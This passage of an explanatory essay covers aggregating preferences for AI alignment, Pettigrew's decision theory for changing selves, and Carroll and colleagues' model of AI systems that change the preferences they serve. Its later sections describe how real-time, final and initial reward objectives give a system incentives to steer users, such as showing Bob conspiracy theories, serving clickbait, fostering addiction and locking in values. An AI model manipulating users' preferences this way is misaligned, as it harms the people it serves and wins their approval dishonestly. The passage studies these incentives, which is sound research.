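A developer could also fit several reward functions instead of combining everyone's preferences into one. Most methods of this kind sort people into groups and fit a reward function to each. In 2025, Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira proposed pairwise calibrated rewards, which don't require groups. The developer fits a small set of weighted reward functions so that, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the functions that score y above z matches the share of people who prefer y to z.

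In the earlier example with a 60% group and a 40% group, two reward functions, one for each group's ranking, are enough to reproduce the 60% vote for A over B when weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The single Bradley–Terry fit put that vote at 42%. However, the functions need not correspond to real groups. If votes split evenly on every pair among three responses, an equal mix of the ranking A > B > C and its reverse fits the data, but so does an equal mix of B > A > C and its reverse.

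An assistant with several reward functions can show users a range of answers, let them choose a perspective, or sample one function for each conversation. But when a single decision binds everyone, the functions have to be combined. Sampling one function gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, which amounts to random dictatorship. Any other method is an aggregation rule with the usual failings.

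MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the maximin rule to groups by training one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. This prevents a majority from overriding a minority, but, as with maximin among individuals, everyone else may lose a great deal for a small gain to the worst-off group. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, and comparing their rewards again requires a common scale.

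In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead let the response depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their method keeps one lottery for each group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted mix of those groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it adjusts the lottery and weight of every group the user belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, stays within the limit of about η/2, even when groups overlap. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups need a larger total sample. If a group's members share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

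They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. Averaged over many runs, the worst-served of six overlapping groups had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with NLHF. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so training on the whole population with NLHF left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The researchers picked the groups partly by judgment, after seeing some of the data, and a choice between coffees is much less contentious than most moral questions.

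Personalisation estimates a separate reward function for each user. Most users provide little data, so these methods usually describe each user by a few weights on shared components, which a handful of answers can determine. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising responses may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already have.

Tailoring responses to groups or individuals can produce large gains when people can receive different things. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, while one that matches the response to each user's type averages 1. If both halves have to live with the same outcome, as with the hospital's kidney, the average is still 0.5, however much information the system has about them.

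### Limiting the harm to each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, address decisions that affect everyone. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the system repeatedly chooses between two options. For each decision, take the difference between the two options' features and multiply it by the system's chance of choosing the first option minus ½. The average over all decisions is the system's impact, ψ. If person n's weights are θₙ, her welfare compared with choosing at random is simply

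Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

This makes it easy to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and setting a minimum for one person cuts off part of that shape, leaving another flat side. Finding the highest total welfare that meets every minimum is then a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. A minimum for a group works the same way, with the group's combined weights in place of one person's.

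Suppose half of an assistant's decisions are between a blunt and a tactful answer, and half are between a detailed and a brief one. Persons 1 and 2 put a weight of 3 on bluntness and 1 on detail, while person 3 puts −4 on bluntness and 1 on detail:

| Method | Blunt | Detailed | Persons 1 and 2, each | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
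| Random dictatorship | 67% | 100% | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 62.5% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Maximin | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The floor has the same effect as increasing person 3's weight in the total from 1 to 1.5. At that weight, bluntness doesn't change the total, and the assistant mixes blunt and tactful answers to keep her at exactly 0. A floor of 0 is always achievable because choosing at random meets it. Maximin corresponds to the highest floor that everyone can have at once.

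Floors also reward exaggeration. If person 3 claimed a weight of −5 on bluntness, the assistant would be blunt only 60% of the time and her true welfare would be 0.05 instead of 0. Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, since only the direction of each preference counts. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that its loss of welfare has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite.

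They compared the methods on four datasets of people's choices, which covered kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and responses from language models. From each participant's choices, they estimated how much weight she gave to each feature of the options, and they calculated how each method would affect her. Participants mostly disagreed about how much the features mattered in the kidney and food data, and about whether a feature counted for or against an option in the trolley and language-model data. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, so the worst case did not appear.

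The language-model data covered 2,387 people. Ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total welfare each left some of them worse off than choosing at random would. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to governance to decide how much everyone else should give up for them.

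The guarantee is only as reliable as the fitted weights. The paper describes the language-model responses with 15 features and does not claim that 15 are enough in practice. If someone objects to something the features leave out, her calculated welfare may stay above the floor while the system makes her worse off. The calculation also requires knowing which decisions the system will face.

### People and issues outside the sample

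A developer can ask only some people about some issues, but the resulting policy applies to everyone and to issues nobody was asked about. Tianyi Qiu's framework of representative social choice treats this as a statistical problem. The data are a random sample of person-issue pairs, which the aggregation rule uses to choose a policy for the whole population and all the issues.

A standard result from learning theory shows how such a rule can generalise. Suppose a developer compares K candidate policies on n sampled pairs, recording for each pair whether the person approves of what the policy does on that issue. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every policy's approval rate in the sample is within

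√(log(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true rate. For 1,000 policies, 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. A policy that wins in the sample by more than twice that margin is therefore very likely to have the highest approval in the population as well. The number of policies matters only through its logarithm, but a very flexible set of policies needs more data, because some of them will fit the sample by accident.

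The same reasoning applies to other scores that average over the sample, but it doesn't show which score to use. A policy's 60% approval may come from a different 60% of people on each issue or from the same 60% every time, and the approval rate is the same either way. The guarantee also depends on drawing people and issues at random from those the policy will affect. Volunteers in an online survey are not a random sample of patients, and nobody can sample issues that have not yet come up.

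## When a person's values change, which values should count?

One person's preferences at different times can conflict, much as different people's do. Derek Parfit described two cases in 1984 that suggest opposite answers. In the first, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He also makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he asks her in middle age, his earlier values seem to have a strong claim. In the second case, someone who always wanted to be a poet changes his mind. It would be odd to tell him to write poems because he used to want to.

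In both cases the change just happens, but some choices also change a person's values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like before having it and it changes what she cares about. Her main example is becoming a parent. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) argues that people who don't know what it is like to be a parent can't rationally decide whether to become one based on what they think it would be like for them.

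Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, states the problem in terms of expected utility. The value of an act a is

V(a) = sum over all states s of P(s, given a) × U(a, s)

where P is how likely the person thinks each state of the world is if she chooses a, and U is how much she values the outcome. The formula needs one utility function, but a person whose values change has several.

### Answers that keep one utility function

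The simplest answer is to use the values a person has when she decides. These are the things she actually cares about, and someone who readily set them aside would hardly count as valuing them. The philosopher Sarah Moss put a stronger version of this view to Pettigrew, on which a person's present utilities already include how much consideration she wants to give to her values at other times, so those values need no separate weight.

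Pettigrew replies that this is right if utilities only summarise preferences, but he takes them to be real attitudes that a person consults to form her preferences. He therefore separates local utilities, which record what she values at a given time, from global utilities, which she should use to decide. Someone could accept this distinction and still hold that the global utilities should equal the present local ones, but that would allow a 20-year-old to sign away her pension without giving any weight to what she will want for decades afterwards.

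A second answer is that a person's deepest values never change, as Stigler and Becker argued about people who stopped liking shoulder pads. Pettigrew accepts this for simple tastes. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate more on Fridays should order chocolate for a Friday, because she values the pleasure of eating on both days.

It is harder to name the constant value in Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she knows that police work would make her value conformity much more. The best candidate for an unchanging value is getting whatever she endorses at the time. Suppose she would rate conservation work at 7 by her present values, which that job would not change, and police work at 8 by the values it would give her. By that standard,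 she should join the police, however much she would have to change. Pettigrew objects that this ignores her present values completely.

Pettigrew also thinks this answer puts too much emphasis on satisfaction in the moment. Chinara wants to have written a novel, gets little from the process of writing, and expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so by this answer she shouldn't begin. Yet it seems rational to work towards something one cares about. The problem disappears if each of her selves rates her whole life instead of the passing moment, but Pettigrew points out that this makes the answer a version of his own solution.

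A third answer uses people's higher-order preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Suppose Giang values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would change him in that direction, and it seems right that he should do so, because his own higher-order preference favors the change.

However, higher-order preferences can change too. Someone who is content to be child-free and glad to have that preference may become a devoted parent who is glad to be devoted. Appealing to a third level of preferences raises the same question again. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher level should always take priority. If someone believes the temperature is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C, she can restore consistency by giving up either attitude. Similarly, Giang could restore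 consistency by no longer wishing to be less serious. Strohmaier (2021), in his review *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages the book gives them. Giang's wish seems relevant to how much his later self should count, even if it isn't decisive.

The last of these answers is that there is one correct utility function, and people's values are their best estimates of it. New parents do sometimes describe the change as learning, for instance when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, the utility a person assigns to an outcome is an average:

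U(a, s) = sum over all candidates O of P(O is correct, given a) × O(a, s)

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks an army career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and that a civilian career is worth 5. Enlisting is therefore worth 5 to her, and she is indifferent. By 30 she will be 90% confident that an army career is worth 9 or 90% confident that it is worth 1, so she will value enlisting at 8.2 or at 1.8. She thinks these two futures are equally likely, and their average is again 5. It therefore makes no difference whether she uses her present evaluation or the average of her possible later ones.

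This works because Effie's confidence today equals the average of the levels of confidence she expects to have later, a condition known as the Reflection Principle. The nobleman doesn't satisfy it, because he knows which way his views will move, but he doesn't have to adjust to them in advance. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. A person should defer to a later view only if it will be better informed, and the nobleman has little reason to think he will know more about peasants when he is older. Pettigrew's main objection is that the answer requires an extreme form of objectivism about value, in which there is a correct number for how good an army career is and another for parenthood.

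### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and adds up their utilities, much as Harsanyi did for different people:

U*(a, s) = w₁u₁(a, s) + w₂u₂(a, s) + … + wₙuₙ(a, s)

The weights add up to 1. The person then uses U* in the formula for V, with her present beliefs as P.

Suppose a woman now rates having a child at 3 and not having one at 6. If she has a child, her later self will rate that life at 10. If she doesn't, her ratings stay as they are. Let w be the weight of her present self, with the rest going to her later self. Then

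- V(child) = 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w
- V(no child) = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

She should have the child if w, the weight on her present values, is less than 4/7, and remain child-free if it is more. Having the child scores 6.5 at equal weights and 5.1 when w is 0.7.

Counting a person's past values can change the decision. Suppose that for years she rated having a child at 9 and not having one at 2, and gave up a lot to save for it. With weights of 0.1 for this past self, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, having a child scores 0.9 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.7, and not having one scores 0.2 + 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.6. Without the past self, the other two weights would become 2/3 and 1/3, and she would remain child-free.

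One reason for averaging utilities instead of preferences is that Arrow's theorem applies to a person's selves at different times as well as to citizens. Three selves who rank three careers can form Condorcet's cycle, and their rankings don't show how much each self cares. Preferences also mix beliefs with values. If a woman refused a job in her twenties because she wrongly thought the firm was failing, averaging her preferences would give weight to that mistake. On Pettigrew's view, preferences follow from beliefs and utilities, so he can combine the utilities and leave out the old beliefs. Her present beliefs are enough because, if they are reasonable, they already reflect what she learned earlier and whatever she can foresee learning.

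He also offers what he calls a dominance argument for weighted averages. He argues that any other way of combining the selves' utilities is needlessly far from all of them. In the example, the present self rates having a child 3 and not having one 6. Suppose the parent would rate the same two lives 10 and 6, so that every weighted average gives not having a child a 6. A compromise of (6, 8) is then not a weighted average, and the weighted average (6, 6) is closer to both selves. The squared distance falls from 13 to 9 for the present self and from 20 to 16 for the parent.

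Paul's argument about transformative experience casts doubt on the 10 in the example, because the woman can't know how she would rate a life she can't imagine. One response is to treat her future values as uncertain. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that she would come to rate having a child at 10 and a 25% chance that she would still rate it at 3, then V(child) = 8.25 − 5.25w, and she should have the child only if w is below 3/7. She could base the 75% on how other parents' values changed. Paul objects that this decision would be inauthentic, because statistics about other people would replace the woman's own sense of what she wants. That is a real drawback, but without the statistics she would be ignoring her best evidence about her future self, whose life the decision will shape.

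### Setting the scale and the weights

The ratings must also be on a common scale, which raises the same problem as comparing different people. The problem is slightly worse for changing selves because the choice can determine which selves exist. In Harsanyi's theorem the group is fixed, so adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every total equally. But the devoted parent exists only if the woman has a child. The parent's ratings would describe her preferences equally well with 5 added to each, yet having a child would then score 15 − 12w, and the threshold would rise from 4/7 to 3/4. The selves therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit.

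One method Pettigrew considers is to find fixed points, which are outcomes whose value to the person stays the same. Two are enough to anchor every self's scale. They could be avoiding a week of toothache and having an ordinary quiet week, if how much she cares about each has never changed. Fixed points are easier to find within one life than between strangers, but a deep enough change may leave none. Giving every self's scale the same range removes the need for them, but if parenthood makes her care more about everything at stake, this method would hide that change.

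It also matters how much weight each of a person's past, present and future selves gets. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate with the same title as his book, Pettigrew describes the present self as the current decision-maker for a group. It owes some weight to future selves because the decision affects them, and perhaps some to past selves because it benefits from their sacrifices. These duties don't determine exact weights. He also thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who are more like the present one. He takes this idea from Parfit, who thought that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves, such as memories and character, come in degrees.

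Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, whose case is a modern version of the nobleman's. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself. But the theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it permits either choice. Similarity favours Fernando's present self, but it also favours the present self of Burri's Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew doesn't claim to list every consideration that bears on the weights,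 so his theory is compatible with that judgment, but the judgment has to come from outside the theory.

A person's views about the weights can change as well. Suppose the woman in the example thinks her present self should have a weight of 0.7, but as a parent she would think it should have had 0.3. Averaging the two views again requires weights. One could look for a weight w for her present self that equals the average it produces, so that w = 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w). The solution is 0.5, and she should have the child. But this method gives a self more weight for claiming more. If her present self claimed 0.9, the solution would be 0.75 and she should not have the child, and if it claimed all the weight, it would get all of it. On Pettigrew's view, this calculation isn't needed, because the self who currently decides chooses the weights, within the limits of its duties to the other selves. This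 is workable, although the present self then decides how much its own values count.

Weights that always favour the present self also leave a person open to exploitation, an objection Pettigrew develops from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's criticism of Parfit. The nobleman might pay a lawyer to give away his land and later pay another to undo it, ending up where he began but poorer. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't show that someone is irrational. The lawyers could take the same fees from two people who wanted opposite things, and neither would have made a mistake. This reply is more convincing the more one accepts that the young and the middle-aged nobleman are like two people.

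### Selves who are easy to please

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. He concludes that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do. Suppose that as a wife she would rate marriage at 7 and single life at 8, while as a single woman she would rate single life at 3 and marriage at 6. The relevant ratings are 7 for marriage and 3 for single life, so she should marry, even though she will wish she hadn't. Pettigrew's rule likewise counts her later selves' ratings only of the lives they lead, but it also counts her present self's ratings of both lives.

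In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that such cases threaten to make theories of well-being incoherent if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Marriage seems better for her on the figures above (7 against 3), but as a wife she would prefer single life, which implies that single life is better. Pettigrew's rule can advise her without resolving this conflict, because it ranks her options without claiming to measure how good each life would be for her.

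Counting later selves' ratings of their own lives favors any act that creates a contented self. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a person with a spouse, friends and a love of philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that replaces all her desires with a desire to know more about the world. Suppose she now rates her present life at 8 and life after the pill at 1, but would rate the latter at 10 once she had taken it. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, taking the pill scores 10 − 9w, so she should take it if w is below 2/9. If every remaining day counted as a separate self with equal weight, w would be close to zero and she should take the pill.

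Weighting by similarity is Pettigrew's main protection against this, because the person after the pill would share hardly any of her present values. It works only if the scale has an upper limit. If the pill could produce someone who rated her life at 100, the weighting would favor taking it unless her present self's weight was at least 0.93. Giving less weight to dissimilar selves also discourages good changes as much as bad ones. Pettigrew wants people to be able to escape their present values, but the more those values would have to change, the less weight goes to the future self who would be glad of the change.

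### When may others influence the choice?

Governments sometimes nudge people, for example by putting healthy dishes at the top of a cafeteria menu without removing any others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the practice, hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, provided they had full information, had time to reflect and made no errors in reasoning. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Open for Debate, Pettigrew argues that this test fails when a nudge changes people's values. If a government steered him into adopting a child, he would come to love the child and approve of what the government had done. Steering him with months of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail would also pass the test. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a similar concession that some people will agree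 they are better off whichever way they are nudged.

Pettigrew first repairs the test by requiring that the person would assent both before and after the nudge. This rules out steering someone who wants to remain child-free into adopting. But he and Bykvist have each described a kind of case that the stricter test gets wrong. Suppose a man rates being a parent at 8 and being child-free at 7, and will keep these ratings if he has no child. If he becomes a parent, he will rate parenthood at 2 and being child-free at 1. He prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward parenthood passes, yet it leads him from a life he would value highly to one he would value very little. Pettigrew ends the post without a test that works.

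His Aggregate Utility Solution does better with this example. Parenthood scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and the child-free life scores 7, so the nudge is a mistake unless the man's present self has a weight above 5/6. But the solution would be too permissive as a test for governments. An official who gave the woman in the earlier example a present weight of 0.5 could justify steering her into having a child she doesn't now want. The theory gives her some latitude to set her own weights when she makes that choice herself, but the official has no obvious claim to that latitude.

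## What happens when an AI can change the preferences it serves?

Unlike an official who chooses to nudge somebody, an AI system can end up steering people's values without anyone choosing that outcome. A system that maximises a person's approval can gain it either by doing what she wants or by changing her preferences so that she approves of what it does, as when Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this situation, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

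### Rewards that can change

A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. The states S and actions A are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Θ is the set of a person's possible cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, and has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next pair of world state and cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

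A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward according to R_θ. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, meaning every θ that some policy could produce. If no policy is, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose a function U(ξ) that scores each whole history ξ.

To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. The model includes an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of her cognitive states under this policy. A policy influences her if it changes that distribution, and an objective has an influence incentive if all its optimal policies influence her.

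This definition includes side effects. If a system were rewarded only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change people, the objective would have an influence incentive. Tom Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the incentive exists only if the system could do better by controlling the person's reward function. The broader definition seems more useful here, since side effects can change people just as much. But the influence it covers isn't necessarily bad, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change.

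### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Bob's cognitive state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
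| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps when Bob is in the other state. The optimal policy under his natural values is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to like them, while the optimal policy under his influenced values is always to show them. No policy is optimal for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. This is the real-time reward objective. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three, showing conspiracy theories scores higher, 100 to 30, and the gap grows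 with each further step.

If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his natural self should arguably score it far below −100. To prevent the influence over ten steps, his score for the first step would have to be below −800. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither self would have a reason to stop. The calculation also assumes that both selves' scores are on a common scale, which is as hard to justify as it is between different people.

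Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a woman scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first cognitive state, and influence moves her to a second state in which she scores them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over three steps, influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while never influencing her earns 15. The objective violates the Pareto condition among her selves because the second self scores both actions higher.

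### Holding on to the original values

The initial reward objective scores every step by the values a person has at the start, θ₀. Later evaluations don't count, so the system gains nothing by making them more favorable. If Bob starts in his natural state, this works, and the system leaves him alone.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function. That function gives 100 to every step at which the system shows him conspiracy theories, so the best policy is to show them at every step. If Bob changes his mind by chance, the system will change it back, even though he would then score this at −100. His new values have no effect on the objective. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term from earlier discussions of value lock-in across whole societies. Relearning Bob's values every month may not help, because the system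 would have kept them the same.

This can happen even if the system doesn't value preserving Bob's beliefs, as long as it prefers actions that happen to preserve them. In another example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. Each finished dish is worth 25 points, and the person also gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes her like it more, so each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

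Suppose she starts out caring only about plates, so θ is 0. She notices that she could help the team's score by carrying an onion on her way back across the kitchen. But this would raise θ to ½, and she might then spend more time on onions, which earn no points under her original reward function. A robot that maximises initial reward would therefore try to stop her from delivering that first onion. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead block the plates until she learned to prefer onions, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate.

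Initial reward can also lead people away from the values it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it. If his assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and hate it. According to his initial values, the assistant should encourage him at every step, even after he has changed his mind and gives each step a score of −10. The policy would be the same if he gave each step −1,000, because the objective counts only his initial values.

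### Eight ways to score a history

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the score that reward function R_θ gives to step t, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step, and θ_H is her final state. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the sum over all steps.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Main failure |
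|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states with high scores |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Only the last self has to approve, however the system won its approval |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | A system that ignores later values has no reason to alter them | Causes lock-in, or changes people as a side effect |
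| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) × r(θ, t) | People's values should count as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that preserve the natural evolution | Rule out influence first, then satisfy people | Excludes good influence and often leaves little except inaction |
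| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ\*, t) | One cognitive state, θ\*, is the right judge | Someone must choose θ\*, and pursuing its aims can lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and at least as good for all | No self should be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

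A weighted sum over selves, like Pettigrew's, would be another option, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. It favours influencing Bob even with a single step, because he scores the influence at 100 afterwards, while his natural self would have scored inaction at only 10. Standard RLHF resembles this objective because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The resemblance is loose, since RLHF also combines the judgments of many people in different states of mind.

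The next table shows the best policy under seven of the objectives in four examples. It omits privileged reward, which depends on which θ\* the designer picks. The third example is a news reader who trusts a website but will lose that trust if it shows her clickbait. In the fourth, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, including at times when she is tired. Bob starts in his natural state. Where several policies are optimal, the table follows Carroll and colleagues in showing the least desirable one.

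| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Influence until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
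| Myopic | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Natural shifts reward fails for Derek because it scores each step by the values he would have had without the assistant. He would still have wanted to be a poet, so the objective scores by that ambition even after the assistant has changed what he wants. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid objectionable influence in the first three examples. But their best policy in all four is inaction, since Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction.

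### Why the safest objective may do nothing

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total that reward function R_θ gives to policy π, then π is unambiguously desirable when

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Inaction always meets this condition. ParetoUD improves on inaction only when another policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

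ParetoUD works well for people whose possible selves agree that their present situation is bad. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. It doesn't need to compare one self's gains with another's, because each self compares only its own scores, but for the same reason it can't determine which career to encourage.

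Each time the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, his natural self loses 110 points relative to inaction. Any policy with even a small chance of showing them therefore fails the condition, however much the influenced Bob would enjoy them. The condition gives each reachable self a veto over every departure from inaction, which protects Bob but also lets the tired Diana block her trainer.

A more powerful system also has to satisfy more selves, because a cognitive state is reachable if any policy could produce it, including policies no developer would use. Suppose months of manipulation could convince Taylor that all career advice is a plot. That self would rather the system did nothing, so the system may no longer encourage either career, even if it never manipulates anyone. The designer could leave such states out of Θ, but would then be deciding which of Taylor's possible selves should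 count.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. This is good advice for a feed of conspiracy theories, but less so for an AI personal trainer, since people often hire trainers to make them do things they don't feel like doing.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a less strict approach, which limits what the system may do according to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, the limits might restrict how far the system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Within those limits, the system maximises an estimate of that person's well-being. This allows more useful help than a veto does, but somebody has to set the limits, and the system can't observe well-being directly.

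### Longer and shorter horizons

With a horizon of two steps, Bob's system had no incentive to influence him, which suggests keeping horizons short. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues supports this for real-time reward. It covers finite deterministic models in which a person has two possible reward functions and one action changes her permanently from the first to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy earns without it, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough.

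The proof works because influence loses a fixed amount of reward, while its benefit grows with the number of steps. The system takes a certain number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and loses a certain amount of reward, C, in doing so. If each later step then gains g on average, influence yields more total reward once g times the number of remaining steps exceeds C. A finite model has only a limited number of fixed action rules to compare, so a single horizon is long enough for influence to beat them all. Bob's example falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. Compared with inaction, influence loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so over H steps it yields more total reward when 90(H − 1) is more than 110, which first happens at H = 3.

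Clickbait is an example where a short planning horizon makes things worse. In an invented case, a trusting reader gives ordinary news a score of 2 and clickbait 3, but clickbait permanently destroys her trust, after which she gives news 1 and clickbait 0. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait first and then news, for a total of 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 over ten steps. A system that plans all ten steps at the start shows news nine times and clickbait once at the end, for a total of 21. A system that made a new ten-step plan at every step would never show clickbait, because it would never reach the end of a plan.

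YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender discover strategies that take many steps, such as making users addicted. In one model by Carroll and colleagues, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore introduce an incentive to influence the person, and lengthening it again to 20 would remove that incentive.

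It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but its prediction depends on what the user will watch next, which depends on its own later recommendations. If the developer keeps retraining it on data from the latest version, each round amounts to a step in a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

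### Do trained systems learn to influence people?

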